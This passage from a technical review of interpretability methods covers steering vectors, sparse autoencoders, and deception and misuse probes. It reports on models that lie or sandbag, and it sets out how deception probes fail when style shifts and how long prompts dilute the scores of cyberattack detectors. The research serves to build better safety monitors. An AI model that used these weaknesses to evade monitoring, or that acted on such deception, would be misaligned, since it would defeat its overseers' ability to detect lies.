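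The straight method widens the spread for reasons that aren't obvious. The model's scores are dot products with the normalised final hidden state, so if the two end states have similar lengths, the scores at the midpoint are the average of the scores at the ends, multiplied by a constant. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, and the average of two equally wide parabolas centred at 300 and 700 is a parabola of the same width centred at 500. If the end distributions were perfect bell curves of equal width, the straight method would therefore give the right answer, a bell curve centred at 500, and the constant would only make it narrower.

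The widening must then come from places where the model's predictions depart from a bell curve, probably the tails. On a perfect bell curve centred at 700, the number 300 is about 3,000 times less likely than the peak. If the model never made a number more than about 150 times less likely than the peak, then at the midpoint 300 would be 61% as likely as 500, instead of the 14% expected from perfect bell curves. Sarfati and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it implies that a visible bend in the hidden states isn't enough to predict what a straight step will do to the output.

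Steering with probes had the same problem. Linear probes distinguished nine means with 99% accuracy at the last layer, but adding the difference between the probe weights for means of 300 and 700 also changed the spread. Interpolating smoothly between neighbouring probes kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

The researchers fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then added the two displacements to predict hidden states for new combinations of the two, but the predictions did not match the actual averages. A curve fitted while one property is fixed may therefore not work when that property changes.

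### When examples disagree or overlap

Months and number lists have a known order, but most behaviours that safety engineers want to steer do not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour. One tests whether the model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later, such as $10 today or $100 in a week.

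Braun gave Llama 2-7B-Chat two copies of each of 250 questions, one ending in the answer that matched the target behaviour and one ending in the other answer. Each question's difference vector is the difference between the model's layer-13 hidden states for the two copies, and the steering vector is the average of the 250 difference vectors. Braun then steered the model on 500 new questions and measured how much the matching answer's score rose relative to the other answer's. On some questions the matching answer's relative score fell, so steering had moved the model away from the target behaviour.

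Two measurements on the training examples predicted the results:

- **Directional agreement** is the average cosine between the individual difference vectors and the steering vector.
- **Class separation** is the gap between the two classes along the steering vector, in standard deviations.

Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and clearer separation were each associated with larger steering effects and a smaller share of questions that moved the wrong way. These Spearman rank correlations were all statistically significant. The two measurements were also correlated with each other, so they aren't independent evidence.

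When difference vectors point in different directions, steering along their average can move an input the wrong way. Suppose three questions have the difference vector (1, 0) and a fourth has (−1, 1). The steering vector is their average, (0.5, 0.25). Its dot product with (1, 0) is 0.5, so it moves the first three questions towards the matching answer, but its dot product with (−1, 1) is −0.25, so it moves the fourth away from the matching answer.

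Disagreement among the difference vectors also shortens the steering vector, which is their average. If the difference vectors all have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.25 with one another, the steering vector has a length of only about 0.5. Braun found that in the less steerable datasets, the steering vector was shorter relative to the individual difference vectors, which tended to be shorter too. Since Braun applied every vector at the same multiplier, shorter vectors changed the activations less, and this may explain some of the link between agreement and effect size. Length is a poorer explanation for the questions where steering moved the answer the wrong way, because shortening a vector doesn't reverse it.

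Overlap between the classes needn't cause steering to fail on its own. Suppose every difference vector is (1, 0), but the questions vary along the first coordinate with a standard deviation of 10. The agreement is 1 and the separation is only 0.1, yet adding (1, 0) would still move every question by the right amount. Low separation may matter in practice mainly because it tends to accompany disagreement, or because the model barely represents the behaviour at that layer.

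The training prompt mattered less than the behaviour being steered. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, such as adding instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues had earlier found that behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 were also hard to steer in a Qwen model.

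### Telling the two explanations apart

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. Curvature is one possible cause, and it can make examples point in different directions even when every example is correct. On the circle of months, the step from January to February is exactly opposite to the step from July to August. The twelve steps add up to zero, so averaging them into a steering vector for "one month later" would give a vector of zero length. Mixed or mislabelled examples also point in different directions, even if the behaviour lies along a straight line.

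The evidence for curvature is strong because it comes from interventions, but it covers concepts with a natural order and mostly concerns the states between two endpoints. Braun's evidence covers behaviours closer to those that matter for safety, but it is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions put to one model released in 2023. When steering is unreliable for a behaviour with only two answers, inconsistent examples are the better explanation to check first. Two class averages always lie on a straight line, so a dataset of such examples can't reveal a curve between them.

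Researchers could start by comparing the difference vectors of questions whose hidden states lie close together, using data they already have. If the representation follows a smooth curve, close neighbours should have similar difference vectors, and the direction should turn gradually with distance. If some labels are wrong, even close neighbours should sometimes have vectors that point in opposite directions. If the dataset mixes several behaviours, the vectors should be similar within groups and change abruptly between them. Researchers would need to correct for outlier dimensions first, because otherwise the nearest neighbours may share only punctuation.

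An experiment that varied curvature and inconsistency separately would distinguish their effects. The months are a convenient place to start because their curve is known. Researchers could first lengthen the arc between the starting month and the target while keeping the labels correct, then fix the arc and randomly label a growing share of the examples. At each setting, they would compare steering along a straight path with steering along the fitted curve, at the halfway point to the target. A longer arc should harm only the straight path, while random labels should harm both because they shrink the circle by pulling every month's average towards the centre.

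Researchers could then run the same comparison on a behaviour with graded examples, such as a preference for immediate rewards measured at several delays. They would use one group of questions to compute the average hidden state at each level, and another to test three methods with displacements of equal length: the ordinary steering vector, a path along the fitted curve, and a steering vector built after removing the examples that contradict their neighbours. If the curved path reduces the share of questions that move the wrong way and removing examples does not, curvature is the main problem. If removing examples is enough and the curve adds no improvement, the straight direction was adequate and the problem was in the training data.

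## How uneven variance affects sparse autoencoders

Researchers call the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns its features. Uneven variance affects both which features it learns and how reliable they are.

### The objective and one training step

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, write the loss as

L = |x − x̂|² + λ S(f)

Here x is the hidden state, x̂ is its reconstruction, f lists how strongly each feature is active, and S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features are active or their activations get larger. An encoder computes the activations from x and sets any negative ones to zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results, along with a learned offset.

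The main types of autoencoder differ in how they enforce sparsity. ReLU autoencoders penalise the sum of the activations. Top-K autoencoders keep only the k largest activations, so they need no penalty. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes JumpReLU autoencoders as zeroing any activation below a learned threshold and penalising the number that remain.

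Suppose a Top-K autoencoder has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), allows one to be active, and receives the hidden state (3, 1). One training step works like this:

1. The encoder computes activations of 3 and 1.
2. The Top-K rule keeps the 3 and sets the 1 to zero.
3. The decoder outputs (3, 0). The error is (0, 1), so the loss is 1.
4. The gradient for the first feature's direction is −2 × 3 × (0, 1), or (0, −6). With a learning rate of 0.01, the direction becomes (1, 0.06), and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.998, 0.060).

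An activation of 3 now produces (2.99, 0.18), which lowers the loss to 0.67. The second feature stays the same because it was inactive. Training normally updates the encoder too, but its gradient is zero here.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran 20,000 such steps, each with 4,096 hidden states. Their GPT-2 autoencoder had 3,072 features for 768 coordinates, with at most 64 features active for any token.

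### Why high-variance directions dominate

The average squared error is a sum over the principal directions. Each direction contributes its variance multiplied by the fraction of that variance left unexplained. Reducing this fraction from 1 to 0.5 lowers the error by 50 for a direction with variance 100, but by only 0.5 for a direction with variance 1.

*Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, notes that principal component analysis minimises the same reconstruction error when the encoder and decoder are linear. Sparsity changes the solution, but high-variance directions still count more towards the error. In the earlier near-line example, with one coordinate of variance 10,000 and 99 of variance 1, an autoencoder could ignore all the low-variance coordinates and still explain 99% of the variance.

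Rarity has a similar effect. Learning a concept lowers the average error by roughly its frequency times its squared length. A concept of length 1 that is present in half of all tokens lowers the error by about 0.5, while one of length 5 that is present in one token in 10,000 lowers it by about 0.0025.

Delisle and Tan found variance in real models that was almost as uneven as in the near-line. In the middle layers of ten models, massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal direction. Their autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

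The dominant direction also makes individual features unreliable. For example, an autoencoder can reproduce (10, 0) using the feature (1, 0) with an activation of 10, or the features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with activations of 8.33 each. Both options give zero error and stay within a budget of 64 features, so the training objective of a Top-K autoencoder doesn't favor either. Training from different random weights therefore produces different combinations.

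Removing one of the two slanted features leaves (5, 6.67) or (5, −6.67), which has a large error in the second coordinate, where the value should be zero. A feature like this can therefore seem important to the model when it is only cancelling another. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second training run.

Adding a penalty on activation size gives the single feature a lower loss, at 10 instead of 16.7. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred across runs from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or error.

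Delisle and Tan also trained autoencoders on hidden states with the first principal direction removed, then added it back to the output. In the affected models, at least 73% of the top 50 features now recurred. The unexplained variance outside that direction fell by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. So in most models, the dominant direction had distorted the scores and feature rankings much more than it had worsened reconstruction of the other directions.

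### Centring, rescaling and leaving out tokens

Researchers usually adjust the hidden states before training. Without subtracting the mean, the autoencoder would have to reproduce it for every token through its offset or through features that are almost always active.

Dividing all the vectors by one constant lets researchers reuse the same training settings across layers and models. If every vector doubled in length, the squared error would quadruple but the sum of the activations would only double, so the same λ would enforce sparsity half as strongly. Dividing by a constant leaves the relative variances unchanged.

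Rescaling each vector to the same length stops a few long vectors from dominating the loss, but it can make reconstruction less accurate when the original lengths matter. In Delisle and Tan's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a version of this step raised the unexplained share of variance outside the first principal direction from 32% to 47%, measured on the original scale.

Leaving out the first token position is a direct way to remove massive activations, but it works only if they occur mainly at that position. The table gives the share of variance along the first principal direction in texts of up to 128 tokens.

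| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with a start marker | 97% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without a start marker | 98% | 91% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

A more general method is to drop every unusually long vector from training, wherever it occurs. But an autoencoder trained this way can fail badly on the tokens excluded from training. When Delisle and Tan dropped vectors more than ten times the median length, their GPT-2 autoencoder did slightly better than the standard one on ordinary tokens. Across all tokens, however, its error outside the first principal direction was 77 times the variance it was supposed to explain. Engineers who insert such an autoencoder into a running model should therefore leave unusually long hidden-state vectors unchanged.

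### Whitening the hidden states

Whitening equalises the variance in every direction, so it seems like a direct way to remove the bias. Sarawatula and Klindt tested it on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Gemma 2 2B. They trained ReLU and Top-K autoencoders on 500 million tokens, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features and at several levels of sparsity, each with and without whitening.

The autoencoders were scored with SAEBench, a set of standard tests. The prediction score measures how well the model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its hidden states. Sparse probing measures how accurately a single feature can perform 35 yes-or-no classification tasks. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting 20 features stops a classifier from relying on a confounder, such as gender when it predicts profession. Targeted perturbation tests whether deleting 20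 features linked to one class harms the classifier for that class without harming the others.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Prediction score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
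| Targeted perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved sparse probing by about 7% for both types but reduced explained variance by about 5%. The other two interpretability measures improved significantly only for ReLU autoencoders. The paper reports a 372% gain in targeted perturbation, from 0.021 to 0.098, but this is still below the 0.141 that Top-K autoencoders scored without whitening. Someone who already uses Top-K autoencoders can expect whitening to improve single-feature probes but little else. The averages pool both models and all settings, so they don't show whether each model and setting benefited.

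Sarawatula and Klindt's loss doesn't give equal importance to all directions, although they say their method does. They convert each reconstruction back to the original coordinates before computing the squared error, so an error of one standard deviation still adds 100 to the loss along a direction of variance 100 and 1 along a direction of variance 1. Whitening changes the encoder's input and the coordinates in which the autoencoder measures sparsity. The gains probably come from these changes or from easier optimisation.

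Delisle and Tan's results suggest that whitening improves reconstruction mainly in extreme cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the error outside the first principal direction by 39% but multiplied the total error by 2.4. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, it changed the error outside that direction by less than 2%.

### How straight features cover a curved concept

Concepts such as months lie on a circle, but each feature is a single direction. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the autoencoder spreads n features evenly around it, with one active at a time. Each feature then covers one stretch of the circle, which researchers call tiling. The average squared error is 0.18 with 4 features, 0.05 with 8, and 0.013 with 16. Three features set 120 degrees apart could reproduce every point exactly if two could be active at once.

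Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for both solutions in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of autoencoder and studied curved concepts such as years, weekdays and colours. All five types spread each concept over many partly redundant features, each active on part of the curve, rather than using a small, fixed group of features for each curve. Some of the features for years responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years.

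Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Different runs can divide the same curve into different features, and steering with one feature can push a hidden state off the curve. Only 44% to 68% of all features recur even after Delisle and Tan's correction, and differences in how runs divide curves could account for some of this remaining instability. Neither paper tests whether features on curves recur less often than other features.

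Tiling may also use up features needed for rarer concepts. Suppose a circle of radius 1 is present in 10% of tokens, and a straight concept of length 1 is present in one token in 10,000. Going from 8 features to 16 on the circle lowers the average error by 0.0037, or about 0.0005 per feature. One feature for the rare concept lowers it by 0.0001. Adding a feature to the circle lowers the error more than adding one for the rare concept until the circle has about 19 features.

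A single circle therefore causes a limited delay, but other shapes could be worse. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) simulated an autoencoder with 100 million features. One common concept was curved, and its error fell very slowly as it received more features. Most of the features went to this concept, so the autoencoder discovered only 3 million concepts.

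Michaud and colleagues don't claim that this happens in real models, because nobody knows how often real concepts occur or how quickly their error falls. When they trained small autoencoders on points whose distance from the centre varied, tiling did not occur and the error soon stopped falling. If real concepts vary in strength this way, crowding out may be rare.

### Features that are active on many tokens

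Some features are active on more than 10% of tokens, although the sparsity constraint should make this uncommon. These dense features are hard to interpret, and some researchers have treated them as training artefacts and added penalties to remove them.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) deleted the subspace spanned by the dense features from the hidden states of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned far fewer dense features, which did not happen when they deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features. The dense features therefore come from something in the hidden states, not from the training procedure alone.

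Many of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Feature activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs track a token's position in the text. Others affect the certainty of the model's next-token predictions, and deleting one of these from the hidden states changed the spread of those predictions.

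The deletion experiment shows that the subspace is real, but it doesn't show that each feature in it is meaningful. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features and accept that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse ones. They also point out that the features may span the right subspace without lining up with the directions the model uses.

Delisle and Tan's results show how both sides can be partly right. The first principal direction is a real property of the hidden states, and features that point closely along it recurred in every training run. But features that only partly align with it and reconstruct it together almost never recurred (0% to 2.6% of the time). Whether a feature recurs across runs is therefore a better test than how often it is active.

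### Can autoencoder features replace plain probes?

An autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states well and still miss a safety-relevant concept. Suppose the hidden states have a total variance of 1,000, and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts accounts for 0.1 of it. An autoencoder that misses this difference fails to explain only 0.01% of the variance. If the remaining variance along the direction of this difference is 0.001, the two groups' means are 20 standard deviations apart, so a linear probe on the original hidden states would separate the groups almost perfectly.

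In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. For each autoencoder probe, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the classes. They then tested whether adding these probes to five standard methods improved results when they used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset.

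With plenty of balanced data, someone choosing among probes would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of 113 datasets, and average test performance would have fallen slightly. The autoencoder probes did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. They also did not beat logistic regression on the hidden states when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse on text that differed from the training data.

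*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found a similar result for deception. It trained probes to detect several kinds of lies in Gemma 2 27B, and autoencoder features gave no clear improvement at the one layer it compared. Some probes did improve with these features in a setting where the model was under pressure to cause harm.

These comparisons are good reason to start with a plain probe, but they don't establish that uneven variance limits the autoencoders' performance. Selecting a few features can also discard information that the full reconstruction contains. The dominant direction, at least, made little difference on four text classification tasks. When Delisle and Tan compared their corrected autoencoders with standard ones on these tasks, using 20 features each, average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in every model.

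Autoencoder features may still help researchers examine what a probe relies on, if they don't treat large activations as a sign of influence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for truthful and deceptive answers in Gemma 2 9B. It ranked 16,384 features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. A feature's average activation was almost unrelated to its effect on the answer (correlation of 0.07).

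Researchers could test whether an autoencoder has missed a concept by training the same linear probe on the original hidden states, the full reconstructions, the errors (x − x̂) and the selected features. If the probe works on the hidden states and the errors but not on the reconstructions, the autoencoder has left the concept out. If it works on the reconstructions but not on the selected features, the feature selection has missed the concept.

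## Deception and misuse probes on data unlike their training data

A probe can separate its test examples almost perfectly and still fail in use. Researchers usually draw test and training examples from the same collection, so any feature that accompanies deception in that collection helps the probe classify both sets. If the deceptive answers also happen to be shorter or more casual, many directions in the hidden states separate them from the honest ones, and training may pick a direction that tracks length or style.

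### When a shortcut reverses

Suppose the hidden states have two coordinates, the first tracking whether an answer is deceptive and the second how casual its style is. In the training data, deceptive answers average (1, 2) and honest ones average (−1, −2), and each coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class. The best linear probe for these data is (1, 2), which gives style twice the weight of deception because style separates the classes more clearly. The table compares this probe with (1, 0), which ignores style.

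| Test data | Deceptive mean | Honest mean | AUROC of (1, 2) | AUROC of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Same style in both classes | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Styles swapped | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | 0.03 | 0.92 |

On data like the training set, (1, 2) looks like the better probe. When the styles swap, it ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order, although the first coordinate still separates the classes as well as before. Correcting for covariance doesn't help, because (1, 2) is already the covariance-corrected probe for the training data. A control task wouldn't reveal the problem either, because style does predict the label in the training data.

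Drawing half the training examples from the first row and half from the third would help, because style would no longer predict the label and training would produce the probe (1, 0). This probe's AUROC on the original test data is 0.92 instead of 0.999, so a slightly lower test score can indicate a more reliable probe.

### The same reversal in a language model

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) creates this kind of reversal in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the true bit and rivals the other bit. A probe trained only on ally prompts could be tracking either the true bit or the required answer, since the two always match for allies and always differ for rivals.

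One model, a version of Gemma 2 9B, had learned through reinforcement learning to give every rival a false answer. At its last layer, the probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth. In the four models where Jayabahu compared the two probes' directions, their cosine was 0.53 to 0.59, so probes can point in broadly similar directions and still rank examples in opposite orders. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, 0), whose cosine is 0.45, can also rank examples in opposite orders.

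The reversal did not occur in two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret bit. The ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on these models.

The experiment shows that the hidden states still contained the bit. It doesn't measure how much separating the two labels helped, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it.

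Retraining a probe for each condition can also create misleading differences between conditions. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of the system prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. When each version had its own ally-trained probe, AUROCs on rival prompts ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same prompts, so most of the apparent difference between the prompts came from the probes.

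### A pressure test on Gemma 3

Many of these studies build on Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025), who reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for deception probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined how well such probes work when style changes. It used Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt to answer honestly and once with a system prompt to answer falsely. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state of the answer's last token.

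The probe at each model's best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new questions of the same kind. Kumar then added a style to both system prompts, such as pirate, Shakespearean, childlike or sarcastic. The AUROC, averaged over eight styles, fell to 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for 4B, 0.61 for 12B and 0.49 for 27B. Kumar suggests that the larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the small differences in wording that the probe relied on.

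To test whether better training data would help, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training set and tested the new probes on the other four. Their average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data.

In the 27B model, most of the recovery came with a change of layer, since the first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34. Without the extra styles, the probe averaged 0.485 on the four test styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34. Training on the extra styles added about 0.06. Varied data could still help researchers choose a layer where the probe is less sensitive to style.

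These probes also may not detect deception itself. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The 4B and 27B probes separated both these examples and real lies from honest examples with AUROCs of at least 0.998. They seem to detect that the model has been told to deceive, and every styled prompt kept that instruction. Such a probe could still warn that a model has deceptive instructions, but it couldn't show whether a particular answer is a lie.

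### Four hypotheses about how models encode deception

Kumar used the same models to test four hypotheses:

- **One direction:** a single direction separates deceptive from honest answers of every kind.
- **A subspace:** deception needs several directions, with different kinds of lie along different ones.
- **A cone:** deception occupies a range of directions, but their opposites do not signal deception.
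- **An entropy proxy:** probes really detect entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are.

There is clear evidence that the probe is not just a proxy for entropy. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the absolute correlation between probe score and entropy was at most 0.454. Removing the part of the hidden states related to entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

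Kumar also rejects the one-direction hypothesis, but one of the two arguments for this doesn't work. Probes that used only the first principal component had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five had at least 0.908. This shows that deception doesn't lie along the direction of greatest variance, but a different single direction could be enough. The full logistic regression probe is itself a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on its own dataset.

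The second argument is that probes trained on one kind of deception often failed on another. For example, a probe on the 27B model trained on the factual questions scored 0.147 on examples in which the model contradicts its own beliefs. Retraining at the layer that worked best for the target data didn't raise the average. This is better evidence against a single shared direction, but it isn't decisive, because in the two-feature example one direction works in every row, yet a probe trained on the first row fails on the third.

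Kumar calls the subspace hypothesis weakly supported because several components helped but none was significant in a statistical test. The test took the difference between the deceptive and honest hidden states for each question and computed the variances of these differences along their principal directions. It then compared these variances with those obtained after flipping signs at random.

If the test flipped the signs of whole vectors, it had almost no chance of finding a significant component. Each difference vector v contributes vvᵀ to the calculation, which is the same for v and −v. Only mean-centring can change the result, and it removes more variance from the real differences than from the flipped ones, whose mean is close to zero. The largest real variance was 0.80 to 1.00 times the significance threshold in every case, which fits this explanation. The negative result is therefore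 weak evidence against a subspace. The cone hypothesis remains open because its tests depended on finding significant components first.

### Shared directions and how to find them

A single direction can work for several kinds of falsehood even when probes trained on one kind fail on another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others but performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together, also a single direction, did well on every one. The result doesn't show that this probe would work on a kind of falsehood missing from its training data.

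To explain why some probes transferred and others didn't, Ying and colleagues compared probe directions using a cosine weighted by covariance:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a is the probe under test, b is a probe trained on the new kind of data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Directions in which the data barely vary have little effect on it. For example, if the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.0001, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 0.32 but a weighted cosine of almost 1.

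The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found a similarly strong linear relationship in eight conditions with different models, layers and concepts. Uneven variance across directions can therefore make two probes look unrelated by ordinary cosine even when they give nearly the same scores.

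The weighted cosine can't predict how a probe will do on an unfamiliar kind of lie, though, because computing b requires labelled examples of that kind, and anyone who has those can test the probe on them directly. Its close relationship with the probe's performance also arises partly by construction. If b ranks the new examples almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with b's will rank them well too.

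*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) treats generalization as a problem of choosing which directions a probe may use. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-playing deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. The harder tests were a dataset of insider trading reports and one on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on an evaluation.

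A greedy search selected from the first 100 principal components of the role-playing data. At each step it added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, but the probe's weights always came from the role-playing data. The search selected about 15 components for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging, and the researchers measured the results on target examples that the search had not used.

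| Components available to the probe | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen with labelled target data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen by a language model, without target data | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The role-playing labels were therefore good enough for setting the weights once the right components were known. Finding them was harder. Choosing the components with the most variance didn't work, and neither did choosing those with the largest weights in the role-playing probe.

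More surprisingly, the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target data were also unreliable, and on sandbagging they gave an AUROC below 0.5. The two-feature example suggests a reason, though Yoo and Skapars didn't test it. When the styles swap, a probe trained on the new data still gives style its largest weight, but the weight learned from the old data has the wrong sign. A useful component has to separate the classes in the same direction in both datasets.

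For the last row of the table, a language model read the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed, and rated how well that contrast would carry over to other settings. Using the 19 components with the best ratings closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. This method is a promising way to exclude shortcuts before any target data are available, but the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset.

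### One probe or several

If models represent different kinds of lie differently, a set of specialised probes might work better than one general probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. They trained each probe on the same factual statements under an honest and a dishonest system prompt. The wording of the two prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. Adding more facts therefore does little to diversify this kind of training set.

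The standard prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a small validation set, raised this by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a group aimed at particular types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised it by 0.108.

The larger gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose each dataset's probe after seeing the results, which favors probes that did well partly by luck. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half only 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. In a fairer test, on examples the researchers generated of 16 known types of deception, the probe designed for each type beat the standard one for 12 of them. Matching probes to a known threat therefore seems to help, but probably by less than 0.108.

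Natarajan and colleagues also describe a false alarm that resembles the ambiguity in Jayabahu's game. A system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The probe may have been tracking whether the answer departed from the assigned role.

Results can also depend on whether the deception is in the prompt or in the answer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on identical answers that followed honest or deceptive system prompts. All but one of the probes scored above 0.95 on an unseen dataset built the same way. On a role-playing dataset in which the answers differed, the best probe scored 0.706. A logistic regression probe from earlier work scored 0.964 on the same role-playing task with the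 much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so model size may also matter.

More complex probes don't reliably solve the transfer problem. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compared seven types of probe, including logistic regression, difference of means, a two-dimensional truth subspace and a classifier that multiplies pairs of coordinates. In Mistral Small 3.1 24B, six of them were trained on lies from chat conversations and had average AUROCs of only 0.41 to 0.48 on four unfamiliar datasets. The seventh was trained within each test dataset to estimate the best achievable performance, and it averaged 0.93. It also had the advantage of using hidden states from a follow-up question about whether the previous answer was deceptive.

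On one dataset, in which the model falsely denies knowing dangerous information, the five probe designs that read the answer itself scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Reversing the probes' signs would raise these scores but lower the scores on other datasets. For example, the logistic regression probe at the deeper of the two layers scored 0.84 on lies about the model's own identity, and reversing it would lower that to 0.16.

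In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, training probes on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best result. Varied data did help in Kumar's study and in that of Ying and colleagues, but their data varied in a different way. Ying and colleagues included examples of every test dataset in training, and Kumar added training styles that weakened the link between style and label, the same link that new styles would disrupt. The three kinds of chat lie in the mixture may all share the shortcut that fails when a model denies dangerous knowledge. If so, mixing them would leave the shortcut in place.

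### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Google's probes for cyberattack requests had a different problem, which was how to combine the scores of individual tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by placing attack requests before, after or among large amounts of code.

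A probe that averages its token scores almost always misses a short attack in a very long prompt. Suppose each of 100 attack tokens scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a positive average. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 2, so the probe flags the attack. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt, so the probe misses the attack.

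Attention pooling gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but a long enough prompt can still dilute the attack. Even if each attack token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the attack has only 10% of the total weight in the long prompt. The result is −0.4, so the probe still misses the attack.

Kramár and colleagues therefore developed MultiMax, which takes the highest token score in place of an average:

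score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is the hidden state of token j after a small neural network has processed it, and v_h is one of several learned weight vectors. For each weight vector, only the highest-scoring token counts, so adding harmless text can't dilute an attack.

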